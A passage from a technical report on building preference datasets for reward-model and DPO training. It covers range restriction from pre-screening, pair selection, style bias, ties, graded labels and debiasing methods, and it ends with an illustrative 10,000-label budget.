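| Best and worst of 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| Widest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 4.71 | 2.11 | 33.9 | 12.0 |
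| Large Qwen model over a small one | 4.55 | 2.92 | 10.0 | 13.7 |

DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option through pairwise comparisons. They found strong responses, but reward models trained on those responses did about 5 points worse than models trained on random pairs. The researchers treat differences of at least 2 points as meaningful. DeltaUCB picks the pair that could have the widest gap in quality, given the uncertainty in its estimates, and needs the judge to score only two responses per prompt instead of all 30.

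These results are the most direct evidence against using only strong pairs to train a reward model. However, RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can reject a flawed response, so it may not show improvements in distinguishing excellent responses from good ones. The experiment also doesn't show whether the strong pairs did badly because their labels were noisier or because they contained no bad responses.

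In the last row, the larger Qwen model's response always counts as the better one. This method worked best for training a policy and worst for training a reward model. Melikidze and colleagues blame the poor reward model result on the lack of variety in responses from only two models. This lack of variety can also let a reward model learn the two models' styles instead of quality.

### Training a policy directly on pairs

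The case for strong responses is better when a team trains the policy directly. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimizes the loss of direct preference optimization, assuming that the preferred and rejected responses are independent. The probability of a response is proportional to

(π_w / π_l)^(1/β) × π_ref.

Here π_w and π_l are the response's probabilities among the preferred and rejected responses, and π_ref is its probability under the starting policy. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting policy, π_l cancels π_ref and the trained policy reproduces the preferred responses. The preferred responses therefore limit how good the policy can become. A reward model, by contrast, has to score whatever the policy generates later.

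In Pan and colleagues' experiments, improving the preferred responses consistently improved the policy, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Results from Melikidze and colleagues suggest that this finding has a limit. The preferred responses under DTS scored almost as high as those from best-and-worst pairs, 4.86 versus 4.93, but the policy gained only 2.3 points, compared with 11.1. Rejected responses need to be clearly worse than the preferred ones, though they may not need to be terrible. Pan and colleagues also note that training has no signal when the two responses are too alike.

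*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best empirical support for strong pairs. An AI judge scored responses from 0 to 9, and the team trained a policy on different selections of pairs. Pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 led to results 9.35 points higher than pairs where it scored 6 or less, with similar score gaps between the two responses in both groups. Pairs with a score gap of 2 or 3 led to results 1.29 points higher than pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.42 points higher than pairs with a gap of 4 or more. Training also worked better with prompts on which different models got similar scores than with prompts on which their scores varied widely.

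The 9.35-point difference is between two extremes. When the team also required high scores in a dataset that already had moderate gaps, the average rose by only 1.36 points. Several of the benchmarks also used AI judges, which may reward style. Even the strong pairs had a deliberate gap, so the results aren't evidence that near-ties are useful.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, however, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that comparing weaker responses can also improve a model. They trained Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter version. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much stronger models and GPT-4o as a judge, led to an average of 63.0.

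They then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. The quality of the preferred response mattered until it reached roughly the level of the model being trained. This may partly explain the large effect in He and colleagues' study, if their low-scoring responses were below that level.

Two of the 21 pairings made the model worse than before training. In both, the preferred response came from the largest model (72 billion parameters) and the rejected one from a model with 32 or 14 billion. Training reduced the probability of both responses, and Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both are much better than what the trained model can write.

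Another of their experiments shows how much a small difference between responses can change a policy. A Llama model used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After training on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it used 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Training on pairs in which both responses had three headings left the average almost unchanged, at 6.1. If a screen leaves pairs that differ mainly in formatting and judges consistently prefer one format, direct training could greatly exaggerate that preference.

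The choice of pairs sometimes matters much less. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on their own responses, comparing random pairs with a method that picked prompts where the model was uncertain and pairs with large differences in implied reward. The selection method didn't consistently improve win rates and took about 20 times as long per training cycle, though it did prevent some severe losses of general ability in one small model. All candidates came from the current policy, so they may have varied too little for selection to help. The 30 models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* offered much more variety. When Melikidze and colleagues reduced that pool to its 15 largest models, the trained policy did substantially worse, but a pool of the five largest and five smallest remained competitive.

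### When each side is right

Comparing only strong responses makes sense when the reward model can already keep bad responses out of the top scores. Earlier training on pairs with wide quality gaps might provide this ability, or the team could use a separate fact check during reinforcement learning. The judges must also be able to tell strong responses apart, which may require specialists or a good rubric. If they can't, the team pays for labels that are close to random. The benefit should be greatest when training moves the policy far from its starting point, because the order of the best responses matters most then.

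These conditions are less likely to hold if the reward model learns mainly from the screened pairs and the policy still makes mistakes that the reward model didn't learn to recognize in pretraining. In that case, pairs with a wide gap in quality are worth keeping even if most of the policy's responses are good, because one bad response in a hundred is enough to ruin the policy if the reward model scores it highest.

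For direct training, the preferred responses should be at least about as good as what the policy can already write, and the rejected ones should be noticeably worse. A team can therefore screen the preferred responses strictly and leave weaker ones among the rejected. Screening both for factual accuracy also improves the preferred responses, but it helps only if the responses that pass still differ in ways the policy should learn.

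## How to detect and limit range restriction

A team that builds its own preference dataset can measure how much pre-filtering has narrowed the data and add back some of the missing comparisons. Most published remedies address noisy labels or a bias toward style. Range restriction can make both problems worse, but these remedies don't restore the comparisons that pre-filtering removed.

### Measuring what the screen removes

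The easiest precaution is to log every candidate that the screen removes, along with the prompt, the model that wrote it and the result of each check. If the pipeline stops at the first failed check, a response rejected for its length may also contain an unrecorded factual error, such as a false date, so it helps to run every check on a random sample. Reviewers should also read some of the removed responses. If they find 10 sound ones among 200, about 5% of the removals were mistakes, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 9%.

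Range restriction caused by a strong generator doesn't show up in a log of removed responses, because the generator produces few bad responses to remove. A team can detect it by sampling from an older model and the current one on a fixed set of prompts at every update, then comparing the results.

The team should then score a sample of candidates for quality and compare the standard deviation before and after the screen, separately for each prompt. The ratio of the two is the u in Thorndike's formula. The score has to be independent of the screen. The earlier checker's score correlates at 0.8 with substance, and screening on it reduces the spread of substance to 0.71 of its original value but the spread of the score to 0.47, so a team that reused this score would overestimate how much the screen restricted the range of substance.

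Noise in the independent score makes range restriction look milder than it is. If a perfect screen cuts the variance of substance from 1 to 0.22 and the score adds random error with a variance of 0.5, the measured variance falls from 1.5 to 0.72. The ratio of standard deviations then appears to be 0.69, when the true ratio is 0.47. Two independent graders per response would let the team estimate the error variance and subtract it.

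The standard deviation also changes little when filtering removes rare, serious errors. If 1% of responses contain a dangerous mistake that puts them three standard deviations below the rest, removing all of them lowers the standard deviation by only about 4%. A team should also measure the share of pairs in which exactly one response is faulty, which fell from 32% to 4.8% in the earlier example of an imperfect checker.

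### Warning signs in the labels

As the candidates in a pair get closer in quality, judges should agree less often and the share of "slightly better" labels should rise. The drop in agreement can be hard to detect without many pairs. In the invented model, two judges agree on 64% of unscreened pairs and 56% of strictly screened ones. A team needs about 530 pairs from each pool, with two labels per pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For the lenient screen, which lowers agreement only to 61%, the team needs about 3,700 pairs from each pool.

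Agreement also falls when prompts get harder or new annotators join, as may have happened with Llama 2. Including the same few hundred pairs in every batch helps separate these causes, since any change in agreement on those pairs must come from the annotators. High agreement doesn't rule out range restriction, because annotators who share a taste for lists will agree even on pairs that are nearly tied in quality.

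Another check is to train a simple classifier on style alone and see how well it predicts the labels, as Curci and colleagues did with formatting features. As a benchmark, *Patterning in Practice* cites earlier research in which the longer response won 56–63% of the time across open preference datasets.

The raw accuracy of this classifier can be misleading. In the invented model, always guessing the more stylish response predicts the label 56% of the time before strict screening and 57% after it. Style decides many more of the screened pairs, but their labels are also noisier, and the two effects almost cancel. Someone who knew the true quality of both responses would predict 73% of the labels before screening and 64% after it. Guessing by style therefore achieves about a quarter of the possible improvement over chance before screening and about half after it. In practice, nobody knows the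 true quality, but a full reward model's accuracy on held-out labels can stand in for that person's accuracy.

Even if the share is high, the team can't tell from it whether style misled the judges or mattered to them. The classifier also can't account for features the team didn't think to measure.

### Testing the reward model

The most direct test of a reward model uses pairs of responses in the same style, one of which contains a planted factual error. The middle level of RM-Bench works this way, and its results by subject are more useful than the average. The reward model in *Patterning in Practice* was right in 73.2% of these comparisons for chat, 60.6% for mathematics and 52.2% for code, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

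*RewardBench 2* found that planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a good score on planted errors doesn't prove that the reward model will catch the mistakes a policy makes. It's worth adding natural errors from the log of removed responses.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, built a test from 1,000 real Chatbot Arena votes in which the person preferred the shorter response. The other response was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with the person only 32.8% of the time on average. Some of these votes were probably careless, and selecting votes that go against the usual trend raises the share of careless ones, so even a perfect reward model wouldn't reach 100%. A reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%, so the test is useful only alongside others in which the longer response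 is better.

None of these tests uses the responses that a policy will write after training. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing any correction to a reward model on at least two policies, through best-of-N selection or actual training, and measuring changes in the responses' correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement). This takes far more compute than scoring a fixed set of pairs, but a fixed set can miss serious failures.

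### Putting removed responses back

The simplest remedy for missing comparisons is to randomly sample removed responses and pair each with a response to the same prompt that passed the filter. No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of this, so the argument for it is based on calculation.

In the invented model, a label on such a pair gives about four times as much information about the weight on substance as a label on two responses that both passed the strict screen. If a tenth of the training pairs are of this kind, the total information about that weight rises by about 30%.

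Replacing some screened pairs with unscreened ones should also reduce the reliance on style that comes from measuring substance poorly. With the measurement error used earlier, a reward model trained on strictly screened pairs gives style 0.99 times the weight of substance, compared with 0.45 for unscreened pairs. Replacing a tenth of the screened pairs lowers the ratio to about 0.68.

If the team trusts its checker, it can label these pairs with little extra work by treating the removed response as the rejected one, but the reward model may then learn the checker's mistakes. Human labelers, on the other hand, will miss some of the errors in the responses. A reasonable compromise is to collect human labels and send the pairs on which people and the checker disagree to a specialist.

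The sample of filtered-out responses that a team puts back should be random. If it includes only the most obviously bad ones, the reward model will learn to reject gibberish but may not learn to reject responses with wrong dates.

### Pairs that differ only in substance

A team can also create the contrast it wants by planting an error in a correct response and leaving the rest unchanged. For code, it can insert a bug into a working program, as in Code-Preference-Pairs, and run a test suite to confirm that one version works and the other fails. If both versions have the same style, style can't predict the label.

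Editing leaves unintended traces. A comment next to the bug would reveal it, and a language model that rewrites a paragraph to include a false date may also change its rhythm or vocabulary. To address this, Liu and colleagues designed part of their method to capture changes common to all rewrites, whatever the rewrite was meant to alter. A simple precaution is to have the same language model rewrite both responses. Another is to create some pairs in reverse, by correcting a wrong response.

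There is some indirect evidence that pairs built to counter style bias, such as those in the OffsetBias dataset, are useful. The debiasing method in *Patterning in Practice* reweights each training pair based on its estimated effect on a reward model's performance, and it gave OffsetBias pairs above-average weights.

Another approach keeps ordinary pairs but trains the judge to explain which differences matter. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to list the differences between two responses, mark each as material or immaterial, write criteria from the material ones and then choose a winner. They created the training examples with a larger model, hiding the full responses while it wrote the criteria so that it couldn't invent criteria to justify a choice it had already made. During reinforcement learning, the judge earned a reward only if it chose correctly,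 and a larger one if its stated differences matched verified ones.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 74.4% for the best of the 14 other systems. On the easy chat questions of the original RewardBench, it scored 89.4%, lower than 13 of the 14. It also takes more compute to run than an ordinary reward model, because it writes out an analysis of every pair instead of calculating one number per response. And it can learn only from differences that occur in its training pairs, so those pairs still have to include wrong answers.

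### Ties and graded preferences

If judges can't separate two responses, a tie is a more honest label than a forced choice. A standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model handles ties with one extra parameter, θ:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θe^r(B)).

The formula for the chance that B wins is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. When θ = 1, there are no ties. Two equally good responses tie a third of the time when θ = 2 and two thirds of the time when θ = 5.

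Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) show in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that if judges who would have declared a tie must choose at random instead, an ordinary reward model still learns the right order but underestimates the gaps. With the tie parameter θ = 5, their formula gives a learned gap of 0.11 for a true gap of 0.2, 0.58 for a true gap of 1, and 3.08 for a true gap of 4. Adjusting the penalty β can't fully offset this, because small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones.

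No human tie labels were available to test training with ties, so two language models labeled ties in Anthropic's dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. One marked 847 ties and the other marked 3,553. Training with ties helped more when they made up a larger share of the data. The fourfold difference between the models' counts suggests that a team should define a tie carefully before collecting tie labels.

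Graded preferences carry more information in principle. The best-known attempt to use them is the margin loss that Meta tried for Llama 2:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

where m was 3, 2, 1 or 0, depending on the strength of the preference. If the chosen response is ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 1.31 with a margin of 3, so training keeps pushing strongly separated pairs further apart. Nvidia's method for HelpSteer2 instead multiplied the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1. The team has to choose these numbers itself.

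Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the model learn them. Each rating covers a range of score differences, and training finds the thresholds between the ranges. If a rating covers differences from a to b, a pair with a score difference of d receives it with probability

σ(b − d) − σ(a − d).

"About the same" gets its own range around zero, so ties fit in naturally.

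On RewardBench, the best version made 282 errors, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. In those errors, it scored the worse response 0.50 points too high on average, compared with 3.83 for the ordinary model. This difference may come partly from a smaller scale of scores, since the method penalizes large thresholds. The method has only a slim advantage over Llama 2's margin loss. Across six combinations of dataset and base model, it did better on RM-Bench in four and averaged 63.8%, against 62.8% for the margin loss.

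In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested which signals of preference strength are worth using by training reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged every pair. They used each signal only to rank comparisons by strength. Annotators' own statements of whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.41). Faster choices often indicate stronger preferences, but response time did poorly here, perhaps because the annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair.

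Agreement among the four annotators added 3.0 points. With this signal, the reward model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary one. But a team that currently buys one label per pair would still pay for 2.8 times as many labels, because each remaining pair needs four.

None of these methods widens the range of a screened dataset. If both responses in every pair are sound, judges will rarely choose "significantly better", and a model trained on their ratings can't learn how much they dislike errors they never saw, whatever loss function it uses.

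### Dropping near-ties

A team can also estimate the quality gap in each pair and discard the pairs with the smallest gaps. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, calculated the absolute difference between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest differences.

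They tested this with three language models, using GPT-4 to compare each trained policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The win rates rose from 64.8% to 69.9%, from 80.1% to 89.8% and from 64.3% to 75.0%. These results probably overstate the benefit because they come from the best of several cutoffs for each model, which kept 40%, 60% and 50% of the pairs respectively. For the second and third models, keeping only 40% was worse than keeping more.

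The filtered reward models were about as accurate as the others on test pairs. They assigned higher probabilities to their own choices, which Lin and colleagues count as an improvement, but more confidence with the same accuracy isn't necessarily better.

The estimated difference identifies unreliable labels. GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original labels less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest estimated differences, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. Collecting more labels for the close pairs would be expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating a pair's win probability to within 10 percentage points takes up to 97 labels.

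The filter discards pairs with close reward-model scores, whether the responses are equally good or the model has failed to detect an error in one of them. The few errors that remain after a factual screen are subtle, so pairs containing them are among the most likely to be discarded. The filter also ignores the direction of the score difference, so it keeps pairs in which the model scores the rejected response much higher than the preferred one, and many of those labels may be wrong.

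Chen and colleagues did the reverse in the final stage of training. They had their judge evaluate each pair eight times and kept the pairs it got right between two and six times. People may see a clear difference in pairs that a model finds hard, and the model has the most left to learn from those pairs. Before discarding close pairs, a team could ask specialists to count how many in a sample contain a real difference that the reward model missed.

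The team has also paid for the labels it throws away, and a similar filter lowered benchmark results in Djuhera and colleagues' experiment.

### Keeping a separate check on correctness

If the reward model can't learn to reject false statements from its preference pairs, a separate checker can reject them while the policy trains. The checker gives a very low reward to any response that fails, whatever its style. The reward model then only has to rank the responses that pass, which is what a screened dataset prepares it for.

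In the calculation about the top of the quality range, a reward model ranked the worst 1% of responses above all the others, and the policy's win rate at a divergence of 2.9 was 60%. If a separate check catches 90% of those responses and moves them to the bottom, the win rate rises to 93%. The responses it misses still have the highest scores, so at a divergence of 5 they make up a third of what the policy writes. The win rate there is 67%, compared with about 2% without the check. An imperfect check therefore gives the team more time to notice the problem and retrain.

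The checker should differ from the one that screened the preference data, because any error that a shared program misses will pass through both stages. Checking every response during reinforcement learning also takes extra computation. A check for false statements alone rewards vague responses, which are rarely wrong because they claim very little, so the policy must also be rewarded for completeness.

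### What style debiasing costs

A team can directly correct a reward model that rewards length or formatting too much, but the gains usually come with losses elsewhere. *Patterning in Practice* retrained a reward model after reweighting each training pair and swapping the labels of pairs with negative weights. It also quotes results for SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features inside an already trained reward model. The changes in accuracy on RM-Bench, in percentage points, were as follows.

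| Method | Wrong answer has the more elaborate style | Same style | Right answer has the more elaborate style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, 3 targets | +14.2 | −1.5 | −14.0 |
| Reweighting, 15 targets | +10.2 | +0.6 | −5.6 |
| SteerRM, best main result | +10.3 | −0.2 | −5.5 |

The middle column, where style was equal, matters most for range restriction. None of the methods made the reward model much better at picking the correct answer in that case, though they did reduce its reliance on style.

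The method can also severely reduce accuracy on particular kinds of comparison. With three targets, accuracy fell by 44.1 points on comparisons in which the model should have preferred a detailed, harmless answer to a short refusal. The researchers traced most of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a much longer answer was preferred to a refusal. The method had reduced the weight of these pairs because they favored length, although the longer answers were in fact better. Restoring their normal weight reduced the loss to 13.3 points. Estimating the effects of all the training pairs took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips.

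The *BIASREDUCER* method needs much less computation because it edits only the final layer of the reward model. For each new dataset, it finds the features that most affect the scores and reduces their influence. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and 18.0 points on the Chatbot Arena test. Both tests contain only cases in which style favors the worse response, so they don't measure any accuracy lost when style favors the better one.

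Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with an edited reward model. When one policy was trained with the edited model instead of the original, its average response was 285 words rather than 331, and its quality rating from Claude Sonnet 5 was 4.53 out of 10 rather than 4.29. The other policy's responses also became shorter, with no real change in quality.

Correcting one bias can also introduce another. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small Llama model on scores from a Skywork reward model, with a penalty for each extra token. The model's responses became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly on TriviaQA. Its results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

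A team that looked only at length, or only at multiple-choice results, would have called this a success. The paper proves that no score based on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or overcorrects, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. A typical method uses such a set to estimate a feature's influence and then subtracts it, so the corrected model is guaranteed to pass a test on that set. The policy then writes different responses, on which other features may matter more. None of the 30 published methods the researchers surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule this out.

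### Why a statistical correction is not enough

A team can use Thorndike's formula to correct the correlations it reports. When the formula's assumptions hold, as in the earlier example, it raises a correlation of 0.33 back to 0.60, which may stop a manager from concluding that judges don't care about substance.

But the formula gets 0.60 by extending the trend among the surviving responses to the removed ones, which nobody judged. Two groups of judges could rate the surviving responses identically even if one would have firmly rejected the removed responses and the other would hardly have minded their errors. The formula would return 0.60 for both groups, and a reward model trained on either group's labels would be the same.

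Reweighting the data can do more, but only if the screen keeps some of the responses it would normally remove. If it keeps a random 5% of them, counting each one 20 times gives an unbiased picture of the whole pool, though a noisier one than a full sample would. If it keeps none, there is nothing to reweight, so keeping a small random sample helps more than any formula applied later.

### An illustrative budget of 10,000 labels

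The following budget is an untested illustration. It assumes the candidate pool from the earlier example, in which 20% of responses are faulty and a checker removes 90% of those without rejecting any sound ones. It also assumes that every label costs the same, although specialists would charge more.

| Use | Pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses that passed the screen, ties allowed | 5,400 | 5,400 |
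| Second labels on some of those pairs | (600 of the above) | 600 |
| Random pairs from the unscreened pool, two labels each | 600 | 1,200 |
| One response that passed and one that was removed | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Pairs that differ only in a planted error | 800 | 800 |
| Specialist review of disputed pairs | (up to 250 of the above) | 500 |
| Total | 8,300 | 10,000 |

The 600 screened and 600 unscreened pairs with two labels each are enough to detect a drop in agreement from 64% to 56%. In the planted-error pairs, the team already knows which response should win, so people only need to confirm that the original is correct and the error is real. The team could train on 500 of these pairs and test on the other 300, which is enough to measure an accuracy of about 70% to within 5 points.

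If annotators notice 70% of the errors that the checker caught and otherwise choose at random, they will contradict the checker on about 220 of the 1,500 pairs that include a removed response. The last 500 labels are enough for two specialists to review each of those 220 pairs.

With this budget, about 2,400 training pairs contain exactly one faulty response, compared with about 480 if the team used all 10,000 labels on screened pairs. But the team has 4,600 fewer comparisons between responses that passed, so estimates that depend only on those comparisons have a margin of error about 36% wider.

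The right split depends on the policy. If it almost never makes factual errors on the prompts that matter, the team can move most of the 1,500 labels back to comparisons between strong responses. If it still makes mistakes that the reward model misses in testing, more of the labels should go to removed responses and planted errors.
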